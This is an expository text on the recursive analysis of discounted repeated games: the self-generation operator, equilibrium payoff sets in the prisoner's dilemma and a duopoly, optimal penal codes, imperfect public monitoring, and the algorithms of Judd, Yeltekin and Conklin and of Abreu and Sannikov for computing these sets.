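Let W be a closed and bounded set of payoff vectors, the candidates for tomorrow. Let Pᵢ(W) be player i's lowest payoff in W, and let hᵢ(a) be the most that player i can gain today by deviating from the action profile a. The set W supports a payoff vector v if there are an action profile a and a vector w in W such that

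v = (1 − δ)u(a) + δw

and, for every player i,

δ[wᵢ − Pᵢ(W)] ≥ (1 − δ)hᵢ(a).

The equation splits v into today's payoff and the continuation payoff, as in Bellman's equation. Under the inequality, player i gains less today by deviating than player i loses from tomorrow on, if the players respond with the vector in W that is worst for player i. B(W) consists of all the vectors that W supports and all their weighted averages, which the players can reach by using a public signal. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2014) defines B this way for two players.

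The equation for the equilibrium set is V(δ) = B(V(δ)).

### Self-generation

A set W is self-generating if W is contained in B(W), meaning that every payoff in W can be supported using continuation payoffs from W. Every closed, bounded and self-generating set is contained in V(δ). This lets us prove that payoffs are possible in equilibrium without writing down any strategies.

The proof builds the strategies one period at a time. Any v in W is also in B(W), so it is an average of vectors that W supports. The public signal selects one of these vectors, and the players choose its action profile a. If everyone complies, they move to the corresponding continuation vector w. If player i alone deviates, they move to a vector in W that gives player i only Pᵢ(W). If several players deviate at once, they act as if nobody had. In each case the new vector is in W, so the players can repeat the procedure,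 and this determines their actions after every history.

These strategies yield the promised payoffs. Let D be the largest possible gap, over all players and histories, between a player's promised and actual average payoff. Today's payoff is the same in both, so the gap comes entirely from tomorrow on and is at most δD. Hence D ≤ δD, and since δ < 1, D = 0. By the inequality in the definition of B, no player can gain by deviating once, so by the one-shot deviation principle no player can gain from any deviation.

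The argument needs D to be finite, so W must be bounded. If W were unbounded, the players could justify any payoff by promising a larger one tomorrow, justify that promise with a still larger one the day after, and never deliver what they promised.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the set containing just (0, 0) and (1, 1) is self-generating when δ ≥ 1/2. Mutual defection followed by (0, 0) supports (0, 0), since nobody gains by deviating. Mutual cooperation followed by (1, 1) supports (1, 1) if δ(1 − 0) ≥ (1 − δ) · 1. This is the earlier condition for grim trigger, and the proof constructs grim trigger strategies.

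### V(δ) is the largest solution

To show that V(δ) solves the equation, we take any equilibrium. In the first period, after the signal, the players choose some profile a. Their vector of continuation payoffs w is in V(δ), because the strategies after the first period are themselves an equilibrium. A deviation by player i also leads to an equilibrium, which gives player i at least the lowest payoff in V(δ). Player i does not gain from deviating, and still would not if we replaced what follows the deviation with player i's worst equilibrium. So V(δ) supports the payoffs of this equilibrium, and V(δ) is contained in B(V(δ)).

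This assumes that a worst equilibrium exists, which it might not if V(δ) lacked some of its boundary points. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, proves that one exists by first adding any missing boundary points to V(δ). By the argument above, the enlarged set supports all of V(δ). The set of vectors it supports is closed, so it also supports the boundary points of V(δ). The enlarged set is therefore self-generating and contained in V(δ), so no boundary points were missing.

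The other half uses the fact that B is monotone: if W′ contains W, then B(W′) contains B(W). A larger set contains more continuation payoffs, and its worst punishments are at least as harsh. Since V(δ) is contained in B(V(δ)), applying B to both sides shows that B(V(δ)) is contained in B(B(V(δ))). So B(V(δ)) is self-generating and therefore contained in V(δ), which gives V(δ) = B(V(δ)).

Any other closed and bounded set W with W = B(W) is self-generating, so V(δ) contains it. V(δ) is therefore the largest bounded fixed point of B.

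We can find V(δ) by starting with a set known to contain it, such as F*, and applying B repeatedly. By monotonicity, every set in the sequence contains both V(δ) and the next set. Let W be the intersection of these sets. Each time B is applied, every vector in W has a supporting action profile and continuation payoffs. Since there are finitely many action profiles, some profile recurs infinitely often for a given vector, and a subsequence of the corresponding continuation payoffs converges to a limit in W. The incentive constraints are weak inequalities, so they still hold in the limit. Thus W is self-generating and, because it also contains V(δ), must equal V(δ).

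### The prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.6

We start from F*, the kite with corners (0, 0), (5/4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5/4). Each player's worst payoff there is 0, and (1 − δ)/δ is 2/3, so a player who could gain h today by deviating needs a continuation payoff of at least 2h/3.

- *Mutual defection.* Nobody gains by deviating, so any continuation payoffs in the kite will do. The supported vectors are 0.6 times the kite, with corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0.75).
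- *Mutual cooperation.* Each player could gain 1, so both continuation payoffs must be at least 2/3. The part of the kite that meets this condition has corners (2/3, 2/3), (13/12, 2/3), (1, 1) and (2/3, 13/12). Multiplying by 0.6 and adding 0.4 gives (0.8, 0.8), (1.05, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 1.05).
- *One player defects alone.* The other player could gain 3 and would need a continuation payoff of 2, but no vector in the kite gives anyone more than 5/4.

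The set of all averages of these vectors has corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0), (1.05, 0.8), (1, 1), (0.8, 1.05) and (0, 0.75). Repeating the calculation gives a narrower set each time.

| Round | Corner on player 1's axis | Corner farthest to the right | Number of corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.25, 0) | (1.25, 0) | 4 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0) | (1.05, 0.8) | 6 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0) | (1.03, 0.88) | 8 |
| 3 | (0.27, 0) | (1.018, 0.928) | 10 |

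Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give the players equal payoffs today, so any difference between their average payoffs must come from the continuation, which has a weight of 0.6. The largest possible difference therefore shrinks by that factor each round, from 1.25 to less than 0.00005 after 20 rounds. In the limit, only the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) remains. The whole segment belongs to V(0.6), because the players can use a public signal to choose between permanent defection and grim trigger.

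F* is a poor guide to equilibrium payoffs at this discount factor. It contains (1.1, 0.5), for example, but every equilibrium in pure actions gives both players the same payoff.

### Why the starting set matters

The set containing only (0, 0) is also a fixed point of B. If every continuation payoff is 0, nobody can be rewarded or punished, so the players can only defect, and their payoffs are 0. More generally, if the stage game has only one equilibrium in pure actions, the set containing only that equilibrium's payoff vector is a fixed point at every discount factor. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, so B is not a contraction on sets.

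Payoffs from tomorrow on still have a weight of only δ, as in Bellman's equation, but a small change in the set of continuation payoffs can also decide whether the players can use an action profile at all. At δ = 0.6, the segment from (0, 0) to (0.66, 0.66) supports only mutual defection, because none of its continuation payoffs reaches the 2/3 needed for cooperation. Its image under B ends at (0.396, 0.396). If the segment ends at (0.67, 0.67) instead, it supports cooperation, and its image ends at (0.802, 0.802).

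Applying B repeatedly shrinks the first segment to (0, 0), while the second grows to all of V(0.6). Someone who starts with too small a set may therefore conclude that cooperation is impossible. This problem does not arise for a single decision maker, because value iteration reaches the same solution from any starting guess.

### One worst equilibrium for each player

The definition of B uses only one punishment for each player, the worst payoff in W. Abreu's 1988 result about punishment paths follows directly. Since V(δ) is closed and bounded, each player i has a worst equilibrium, with some payoff pᵢ. A path of pure actions can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, in every period, each player's average payoff from then on is at least

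(1 − δ)bᵢ + δpᵢ,

where bᵢ is the most that player i could get in that period by deviating. If a player would deviate despite the threat of pᵢ, no other credible threat would help. Abreu calls the collection of worst paths, one for each player, an optimal penal code.

The worst equilibrium can be much harsher than the stage-game equilibrium. Ray shows this with a simplified duopoly from Abreu's paper, in which each firm chooses a low, medium or high output.

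| | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The only stage-game equilibrium is (M, M), which pays each firm 7. The minmax payoffs are 0. Suppose the firms want to sustain (L, L), where either could get 15 by switching to M. If they threaten to play (M, M) forever, they need 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, which means δ ≥ 5/8.

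They can do better by flooding the market once. After any deviation, including one from the punishment itself, both firms choose H for one period and then return to (L, L). The punishment gives each firm −15(1 − δ) + 10δ. A firm that deviates from it gets 0 today and faces the same punishment tomorrow, so the firms accept it if its payoff is at least 0, which requires δ ≥ 3/5. Any such δ is also high enough to deter deviations from (L, L).

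An asymmetric punishment works at still lower discount factors. To punish firm 1, the firms play (M, H) once and (L, M) afterwards. Firm 1 gets −4 today and 3 in every later period, which it accepts if −4(1 − δ) + 3δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 4/7. Firm 2 gets 5 today and 15 in every later period, so it is willing to go along. At δ = 4/7 the punishment gives firm 1 its minmax payoff, so no equilibrium can be harsher. In both schemes the worst period comes first, and the punished firm accepts the loss to reach the better payoffs that follow.

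### Noisy public signals

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed the set equation for a harder problem, in which players cannot see one another's actions. They began with cartels in 1986 and extended the method to a broad class of games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

Suppose that after each period all players see a public signal y, which has probability π(y | a) when they choose a. The players now attach a continuation vector w(y) in W to each signal, not to each deviation. The set W supports v if, for some action profile a,

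vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y | a) wᵢ(y)

for every player i, and no player can raise the right side by changing only his or her own action. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, compares these conditions to Bellman's equation and proves the same two results as above for perfect public equilibria. Every bounded self-generating set contains only equilibrium payoffs, and the full set of equilibrium payoffs is the largest such set.

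Levin illustrates the method with a prisoner's dilemma that has a good and a bad signal. In this report's running example, suppose the good signal has probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.3 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. One simple equilibrium is for both players to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. At δ = 0.9, each player's expected payoff is 0.68 after a good signal and 0.32 after a bad one. These two payoffs form a self-generating set.

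The players can do better by punishing less often. A defection gains 1 − δ today and lowers the probability of a good signal by 0.6. It is unprofitable if a bad signal lowers the continuation payoff by (1 − δ)/(0.6δ), or about 0.185 at δ = 0.9. If v is the best payoff they can both get when they always choose the same actions, then

v = (1 − δ) + δ[v − 0.1 · (1 − δ)/(0.6δ)],

which gives v = 5/6. After a bad signal, the players can use a public lottery that sends them to permanent defection with probability 0.22 and otherwise lets them continue as before. This works at every δ ≥ 2/3. Symmetric equilibria in pure actions never pay more than 5/6, however patient the players are, because a bad signal occurs a tenth of the time even when everyone cooperates.

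The lottery uses only the two extreme payoffs, 5/6 and 0, although the expected payoff after a bad signal lies between them. This illustrates the "bang-bang" result of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. According to Pearce's 1992 statement of the result, which *Bang-bang rewards* (2005) quotes, every payoff vector in V belongs to an equilibrium whose continuation payoffs are always extreme points of V. An extreme point is not an average of other points in the set; the corner of a polygon is an example.

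The original result needs no lottery if the signal has a continuous distribution, like a price that can take any value in an interval. Players can then use the price itself as the lottery by treating small ranges of prices differently. Under further conditions, an equilibrium that maximizes a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, where weights can be negative, must use only extreme continuation payoffs. The result greatly reduces the number of equilibria to consider, since the players never need finely graded rewards.

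### Approximating the set from outside

Applying B exactly can become laborious because each round may produce a more complicated set. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of corners rose from 4 to 10 in three rounds, although the limit is a segment with two ends. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) gives this growing complexity as the reason the method is hard to implement.

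Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, avoid the problem by fixing the directions in which the sides of the set may face. Their algorithm for perfect monitoring works as follows:

1. Choose directions λ₁, λ₂, …, usually spread evenly around a circle, and a level c for each. The current set W consists of all w with λ · w ≤ c for every direction. Make the levels large enough for W to contain V(δ).
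2. Find each player's lowest payoff in W.
3. For each direction λ and action profile a, find the w in W that maximizes λ · [(1 − δ)u(a) + δw] while satisfying the incentive constraints.
4. Replace the level for λ with the highest value found for any action profile.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the levels almost stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are linear programs, which maximize a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and a computer can solve them easily. Each approximation contains the set it approximates, so the final set contains V(δ).

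The choice of directions can matter a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.6, if we use only the four directions parallel to the axes, the algorithm converges to the whole square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), because any rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides that contains those two points also contains (1, 0). Adding the four diagonal directions gives the correct set, which is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

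Coleman and Sargent implement the algorithm in Julia and run it with 64 directions on a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75. The lowest equilibrium payoff is 3, and their estimate of it is 2.71 after 10 rounds, 2.984 after 20 and 2.9991 after 30. The error falls by a factor of about 18 every ten rounds, as it would if each round multiplied it by δ. The calculation therefore tends to be slower when players are more patient.

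An outer set only rules out the payoffs outside it, so Judd and colleagues also construct an inner set to show which payoffs are possible. They shrink the outer set by two or three per cent and check whether the result is self-generating. If it is, V(δ) must lie between the two sets. For example, shrinking the segment in the prisoner's dilemma by 2 per cent leaves the payoffs between 0.01 and 0.99. Applying B to these gives the payoffs between 0.006 and 0.994, which include the smaller segment, so that segment is self-generating. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* also combines outer and inner sets, for games that move between states.

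The test can fail even when the shrunken set lies inside V(δ). Abreu and Sannikov give a two-player game in which V(0.6) is a thin triangle, and shrinking it by 2 per cent produces a set that is not self-generating. They suggest applying the operator several times. Suppose X is contained in Y, the union of B(X), B(B(X)) and so on up to some round. By monotonicity, B(Y) contains every set in this union, so Y is self-generating and lies in V(δ). The players' payoffs may thus leave X for a few rounds, as long as the union covers X.

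### Keeping only the points that matter

Abreu and Sannikov found a much faster method for two players by asking how an extreme point of V(δ) can arise. Suppose the profile a and continuation vector w support an extreme point v = (1 − δ)u(a) + δw, and neither player's incentive constraint holds with equality. If w differs from v, we can move w slightly towards v. The new continuation vector is still in V(δ) and satisfies the constraints, but it supports a payoff vector slightly beyond v, on the side away from w. Then v lies between w and this new payoff vector, which are both in V(δ), so v cannot be an extreme point. Therefore, for any extreme point, either w = v = u(a), in which case the players repeat a for ever, or at least one constraint holds with equality.

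Their algorithm builds this into every round. It starts with a large set W and with the pure-action minmax payoffs as threats.

1. For each profile a, check whether u(a) itself would be enough of a reward, as a continuation payoff, to deter deviations from a. If so, keep only u(a) for this profile.
2. Otherwise, find the part of W that satisfies both players' constraints, and keep only those of its corners at which a constraint holds with equality. There are at most four. Use each as the continuation payoff after a.
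3. Take all weighted averages of the resulting payoff vectors as the new W. Raise each player's threat to the lowest payoff in the new set, if that is higher than the old threat.
4. Repeat until the set almost stops changing.

This solves the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.6 in one round. A continuation payoff of (1, 1) is enough to sustain mutual cooperation, since 0.6 ≥ 0.4, and (0, 0) is enough to sustain mutual defection. No continuation payoff is high enough to make one player cooperate while the other defects. The new set is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which repeated application of B only approaches in the limit.

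Abreu and Sannikov prove that discarding these points never removes any part of V(δ). Their sets also lie inside the ones that B produces, so they too converge to V(δ). The final pattern of binding constraints often gives equations for the exact corners of V(δ).

### Several states and more players

Part of the argument about extreme points also holds in games with several states, where today's actions affect tomorrow's stage game. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) combines policy iteration where the incentive constraints are slack with value iteration where they bind.

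The idea is easiest to see with one state. Let v be the point of V(δ) farthest in direction λ, and suppose the action profile a and continuation payoff w support v. Since w is also in V(δ), λ · w is at most λ · v. Since v is a weighted average of u(a) and w, it follows that λ · v is at most λ · u(a). A second upper bound comes from the linear program of Judd and colleagues, which finds the best continuation payoff that satisfies the constraints. The algorithm takes the smaller of the two bounds for each action profile, then the largest result over all profiles.

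In the prisoner's dilemma, let λ point along player 1's axis. Starting from the kite, the linear program gives a bound of 1.05 for mutual cooperation, while u(a) gives the exact bound of 1. With several states, the payoff from following a fixed rule replaces u(a), and the algorithm finds it by solving linear equations, as in policy iteration. The algorithm also adds and drops directions as it runs, so the user does not have to guess them.

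The reported running times show large gains.

| Game | Method | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly, 225 action profiles, δ = 0.8 | Judd and colleagues | 48 | 6 min 51 s |
| The same duopoly | Abreu and Sannikov | 8 | 0.34 s |
| Three players, two states, δ = 2/3 | Judd and colleagues | 49 | 3 min 38 s |
| The same three-player game | Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov | 45 | about 3 s |

Abreu and Sannikov call their comparison crude because the two programs were written in different languages, so part of the difference may come from the programs rather than the methods. The comparison may also understate their method's advantage. The older method used 72 directions, which by their formula leaves an error of about 0.003 in the shape of the set, even if the levels have converged to within 0.0001. They estimate that an error near 0.00001 would require at least 1,000 directions, and the time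 per round grows with the square of the number of directions.

For the three-player game, *Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (2020) separates the effects of the two improvements. The new algorithm took 3.5 seconds with the directions held fixed, so most of the speedup came from the tighter bounds.

The supplement also applies the algorithm to three people with random incomes who insure one another informally, with δ = 0.6. Suppose two of them can sign a binding contract to share everything they have between them. The contract protects them if cooperation with the third person breaks down, and it raises their lowest joint equilibrium payoff from about 0.81 to 1.04. But because they now have less to lose from a breakdown, they can credibly promise less to the third person. In the computed example, this loss outweighs the benefit of the contract, and the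 best achievable combinations of payoffs are all worse than without it.

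## How the equilibrium set behaves at a fixed discount factor

We can solve V(δ) = B(V(δ)) by hand for the prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor, not only at 0.6. As before, the players use pure actions and public randomization. The solution has four ranges of δ, one only 0.004 wide, and V(δ) jumps at two of the three boundaries between them.

### The prisoner's dilemma at every δ

The incentive constraints are the ones used at δ = 0.6, now for any δ. The worst punishment is still permanent defection, which pays 0, so when both players cooperate, each needs a continuation payoff of at least (1 − δ)/δ. When player 1 alone defects, player 2 needs at least

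k = 3(1 − δ)/δ.

Player 1 is then already playing a best reply and needs no reward.

When δ is below 1/2, mutual cooperation would require both players to get more than 1 afterwards, which no feasible vector allows. A lone cooperator would need more than 3 afterwards, which is also infeasible. That leaves only mutual defection, so V(δ) contains just (0, 0).

For δ ≥ 1/2, grim trigger is an equilibrium, so V(δ) includes the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It can contain more only if one player is willing to cooperate while the other defects. No vector in F* gives either player more than 5/4, so this requires k ≤ 5/4, or δ ≥ 12/17 (about 0.706). For 1/2 ≤ δ < 12/17, V(δ) is therefore just the segment.

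*For δ ≥ 3/4*, k is at most 1 and V(δ) is all of F*. To support the corner (5/4, 0), player 1 defects alone today, and the players then continue with the payoff vector (5/4 − k/4, k), which lies on the edge between (1, 1) and (5/4, 0). Player 2's average payoff is −3(1 − δ) + δk = 0, and player 1's is 2(1 − δ) + δ(5/4 − k/4) = 5/4. The corner (0, 5/4) works in the same way with the roles exchanged, so F* is self-generating.

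*Between 12/17 and 3/4*, F* contains large enough rewards for a lone cooperator, but V(δ) may not. Suppose V(δ) does. Abreu and Sannikov showed that each corner of V(δ) comes either from repeating one action profile forever or from a profile at which some incentive constraint holds with equality. Mutual cooperation contributes (1, 1) and mutual defection (0, 0). If player 1 alone defects and player 2's constraint holds with equality, player 2's average payoff is 0, so the corner has the form (M, 0). The remaining candidates, in which player 1's continuation payoff is 0, lie inside the set. V(δ) is therefore a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (M, 0), (1, 1) and (0, M).

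To find M, we look at what follows player 1's defection. Player 2 must get k, which is now greater than 1, so the best continuation vector for player 1 lies on the edge from (1, 1) to (0, M). At the point where player 2 gets k, player 1 gets (M − k)/(M − 1). Hence

M = 2(1 − δ) + δ(M − k)/(M − 1).

Multiplying by M − 1 and substituting for k turns this into a quadratic equation,

M² − (3 − δ)M + 5(1 − δ) = 0.

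Both of its roots give sets that solve V = B(V). Since V(δ) is the largest solution, we take the larger root:

M = [3 − δ + √(δ² + 14δ − 11)]/2.

When δ is below √60 − 7, or about 0.746, the expression under the root is negative, so no quadrilateral solves the equation and V(δ) is still the segment.

| Discount factor | V(δ) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| δ < 1/2 | the point (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1/2 ≤ δ < √60 − 7 ≈ 0.746 | the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 |
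| √60 − 7 ≤ δ < 3/4 | the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (M, 0), (1, 1), (0, M) | M, rising from 1.127 to 1.25 |
| δ ≥ 3/4 | all of F* | 1.25 |

At a discount factor of 0.746, the set jumps from having no area to covering 90 per cent of F*, because M appears on both sides of its equation. After player 1 has exploited player 2, a public signal determines whether the players cooperate permanently or player 2 exploits player 1 in turn. At the threshold, player 2 gets this turn with probability 0.17. If the turn were worth a little less, player 2 would need a higher probability of getting it. That would lower player 1's payoff from going first and, by symmetry, the value of player 2's turn. Below the threshold, this process continues until neither player is willing to be exploited.

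At δ = 0.749 the two roots are 1.234 and 1.017, so B has at least four fixed points: the point (0, 0), the segment and two quadrilaterals.

The jump can also mislead an algorithm. Suppose we apply Abreu and Sannikov's method at δ = 0.7459, just below the threshold, starting from F*. Each round produces a quadrilateral, and its M follows from the previous one by the rule

new M = 2 − δ − (3 − 4δ)/(M − 1).

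The first values of M are 1.25, 1.189 and 1.167. By round 12, M is 1.126 and falling by only 0.002 per round. It then starts to fall faster, drops below k in round 23, and in round 24 only the segment remains. A user who took the slow decline around round 12 for convergence would wrongly report a quadrilateral with nearly all the area of F*.

### How far the formula carries over

The formula for M came from solving the set equation, and it holds only for this stage game. If a lone cooperator loses 1 instead of 3, two of the four ranges disappear: V(δ) is the point (0, 0) below 1/2 and all of F* from 1/2 on. The final threshold does generalize. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l, and that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The calculation above then shows that V(δ) = F* exactly when

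δ ≥ max(g, l)/(1 + max(g, l)).

The loss l does not affect the threshold for mutual cooperation, but it does affect the threshold for unequal payoffs, because one player has to accept being exploited. Berg and Kärki (2018) solve for the lowest discount factor at which every payoff in F* is an equilibrium payoff, for symmetric games with two players and two actions each, in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*.

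In larger two-player games we can sometimes find exact formulas in the same way, with a computer doing the first part. Once their algorithm has nearly converged, Abreu and Sannikov know which constraints bind at each corner and between which other corners each continuation vector lies. This gives a system of equations for the corners. For a duopoly with three output levels at δ = 0.4, one corner turns out to be

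((3573 − √12,520,729)/80, 12/5),

or about (0.43, 2.4). They call such a closed form a kind of "holy grail", with the qualification that it is local. The formula stays valid if the payoffs change slightly, but larger changes, or a different δ, can alter which constraints bind, and then there is a new system to solve.

The equilibria that produce the corner payoffs can also be more complicated than permanent cooperation backed by a threat. In the same duopoly at δ = 0.3, the efficient equilibria have to use three action profiles, one in which both firms restrict output and two in which only one firm does. The firms move among the three forever, using public randomization, because deterring deviations from each profile requires a particular continuation payoff that no single profile provides.

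### Finitely many corners, or infinitely many

With two players, perfect monitoring and public randomization, V(δ) is a polygon. Abreu and Sannikov prove that it has at most 3|A| extreme points, where |A| is the number of action profiles. The prisoner's dilemma has four profiles, so the bound is 12, but V(δ) never has more than four extreme points in that game. As far as Abreu and Sannikov knew, nobody had previously shown that the number was even finite.

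The number of corners is bounded because the payoffs lie in a plane. The incentive constraints for an action profile require the continuation vector to lie above one line and to the right of another. Each line crosses the boundary of a convex set at most twice, so each profile can contribute at most four corners with a binding constraint. A slightly longer argument reduces this limit to an average of three per profile.

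With three players, the equilibrium payoff set can have infinitely many extreme points. In their 2020 work on algorithms, Abreu and colleagues construct a game in which, at δ = 1/2, equilibria use only four action profiles. One is a stage-game equilibrium that pays (4, 4, 4). The other three pay (8, 8, 0), (8, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 8), and in each of them only the player who gets 0 could gain today by deviating. Deviating would give that player 3 today, and the lowest equilibrium payoff is also 3, so the player needs a continuation payoff of at least 6 to be willing not to deviate.

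One corner of V(1/2) is (5.5, 7.5, 3). We can generate another from it as follows:

1. Exchange the players' roles to get (3, 5.5, 7.5), which is also a corner because the game is symmetric.
2. Mix this vector with (4, 4, 4) until player 3 gets exactly 6.
3. Use the mixture as the continuation vector after (8, 8, 0), which has a weight of 1/2.

The result is (5.714, 6.429, 3). Applying the same steps to this corner gives (5.588, 6.706, 3), then (5.630, 6.587, 3), and so on without end. The sequence spirals towards

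((9 + √5)/2, (11 + √5)/2, 3),

or about (5.618, 6.618, 3), without ever reaching it. All of these vectors are extreme points of V(1/2).

In three dimensions, the continuation vectors at which a constraint binds lie on a plane, rather than on a line as in two dimensions. The plane intersects the set in a polygon, which can have a corner wherever the plane crosses an edge of the set. In this example, each new corner creates an edge to (4, 4, 4), and the point where the plane crosses that edge generates another corner. The example is simple. It uses only four action profiles, the fewest a three-dimensional set needs, and only one player's constraint matters in each of the three profiles with unequal payoffs.

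With three players, the set of equilibrium payoffs may have infinitely many corners, even with perfect monitoring and public signals, but an algorithm can still approximate the set as closely as we like. With two players, the number of corners is finite, which also gives what Abreu and colleagues describe as bounds on the computational complexity of equilibrium payoffs.

### Without public randomization

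So far the players have had a public signal, which does more than fill in the space between corners. It also ensures that V(δ) never shrinks as δ rises. To see why, suppose that the action profile a and the continuation vector w support v at δ. At a higher discount factor δ′, today's payoff has less weight, so to reach the same v the players need a continuation vector closer to v:

w′ = (1 − θ)w + θv, where θ = (δ′ − δ)/[δ′(1 − δ)].

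Public randomization makes V(δ) convex, so it contains w′. When the discount factor rises from δ to δ′, the weight on today's gain from deviating shrinks by the factor (1 − δ′)/(1 − δ). The discounted penalty for deviating shrinks by no more than that, so the incentive constraints still hold. V(δ) is therefore self-generating at δ′ and lies in V(δ′).

If the players have no public signal, w′ may not be an equilibrium payoff vector, and the argument fails. In *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, Sorin (1986) computed the equilibrium payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma without a signal at δ = 1/4. Mutual cooperation gives (4, 4), mutual defection gives (1, 1), and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Below δ = 1/4, the only equilibrium payoff vector is (1, 1). At δ = 1/4, the set is a square with corners (1, 1), (4, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 4), plus two line segments that extend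 its sides, from (4, 1) to (4.75, 1) and from (1, 4) to (1, 4.75). With a public signal, the set would be all of F*, by the threshold formula above, and F* has an area a quarter larger than the square's.

The players can reach every point in the square by randomizing independently in the first period. If both cooperate, they cooperate forever, and if both defect, they defect forever. If only one defects, they take turns being the lone defector from then on, starting with the player who cooperated. Alternating gives an average payoff of 4 to the player who defects first and 1 to the other. Each player therefore gets 4 if the other cooperates in the first period and 1 if the other defects, regardless of their own first action. This makes both willing to randomize with any probabilities, and the probabilities they use determine the point in the square.

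The construction depends on the exact value of δ. Sorin remarks that computing the equilibrium set at other discount factors "seems quite difficult" and that the set does not always grow as δ rises.

Stahl (1991), in *The graph of Prisoners' Dilemma supergame payoffs*, studies how the subgame-perfect correlated equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend on the discount factor, a setting close to the one with a public signal. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study the game without a signal and ask how much player 1 can get at most in an equilibrium with efficient payoffs. Hörner and Takahashi cite both papers as exhaustive analyses of the prisoner's dilemma, but the second paper's question is narrower than that.

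Their game is the version in which a lone cooperator loses 1. With a public signal, player 1 can get 3/2, the highest payoff in F*, at every δ from 1/2 on. Without one, the highest efficient payoff goes down and up again:

| δ | Player 1's best efficient payoff | Path of play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | player 1 defects alone once, then both cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | the same |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | the same |
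| 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 1.5 | player 1 defects alone twice, then both cooperate |
| 0.75 and above | 1.5 | depends on δ |

Player 1 gets the full 3/2 only if player 2 gets exactly 0. At δ = 1/2, player 2 gets exactly 0 from being exploited once and then cooperating forever. As δ rises, later cooperation counts for more, so the same path gives player 2 too much (0.2 at δ = 0.6). Being exploited twice would give player 2 less than 0, so player 2 would refuse. The players could mix the two paths if they had a public signal. Otherwise, player 1 cannot get 3/2 again until δ reaches 1/√2, where being exploited twice gives player 2 exactly 0.

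When δ ≥ 3/4, the players can reach every efficient payoff vector in F*. To see why, let v₂ be player 2's payoff today. If both cooperate today, player 2's continuation payoff is [v₂ − (1 − δ)]/δ, and if player 1 defects alone, it is [v₂ + (1 − δ)]/δ. In either case, the continuation payoff must be at least (1 − δ)/δ to deter player 2 from deviating, and at most 1 because the payoffs are efficient. Both players can therefore cooperate today if v₂ is at least 2 − 2δ, and player 1 can defect alone if v₂ is at most 2δ − 1. These two ranges cover everything from 0 to 1 only if δ ≥ 3/4. Otherwise there is a gap between them, and a path fails if player 2's continuation payoff ever falls in it.

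Between 1/√2 and 3/4 the pattern becomes very irregular. At δ = 0.72, for example, the gap runs from 0.44 to 0.56. If player 2's payoff starts at 0, the continuation payoffs are 0.389, 0.929, 0.901, 0.863, 0.810, 0.736, 0.633 and then 0.490, which is in the gap, so player 1 cannot get 3/2. On the best efficient path for player 1, player 1 defects alone once, and then the players repeat an eight-period cycle forever. In each cycle, player 1 defects alone in the first period and both cooperate in the other seven. This path gives player 1 about 1.497 and player 2 about 0.005.

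Mailath and colleagues prove that such cycles are typical. The discount factors at which player 1 cannot get 3/2 form an open and dense subset of this range, so every δ in the range has some of them arbitrarily close to it. At each of them, the best efficient path is unique and eventually repeats a cycle. But the range also contains uncountably many discount factors at which player 1 can get exactly 3/2, in some cases along paths that never settle into a cycle. They do not know whether a δ chosen at random from the range has a positive probability of being one of these. They add that player 1 can sometimes do better in an equilibrium with inefficient payoffs, which makes a full description even harder.

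In this game the irregularities end at δ = 3/4, but they can also persist at every δ. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (Yamamoto, 2010) gives an example where, without a public signal, the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is not convex at any δ, however close to 1, and the set of payoffs from pure strategies does not always grow as δ rises. This is compatible with the folk theorem, which does not require V(δ) to have a simple shape.

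### Hitting a payoff exactly

Before asking whether players without a signal can sustain a payoff vector in equilibrium, we need to know whether some sequence of pure action profiles yields it. For patient players, one always does. If the feasible set has L corners and δ ≥ 1 − 1/L, every feasible vector v is exactly the discounted average of some sequence of corners. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this result to Sorin, and their 1991 paper gives a simple procedure for finding such a sequence.

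Write v as a weighted average of the corners. The largest weight is at least 1/L, which is at least 1 − δ. Play that corner today and subtract 1 − δ from its weight. The remaining weights are not negative and add up to δ, so dividing them by δ gives a new feasible vector v′ with

v = (1 − δ) · (today's corner) + δv′.

We then do the same with v′, and so on forever. In the prisoner's dilemma the feasible set is a triangle, so the procedure works whenever δ ≥ 2/3.

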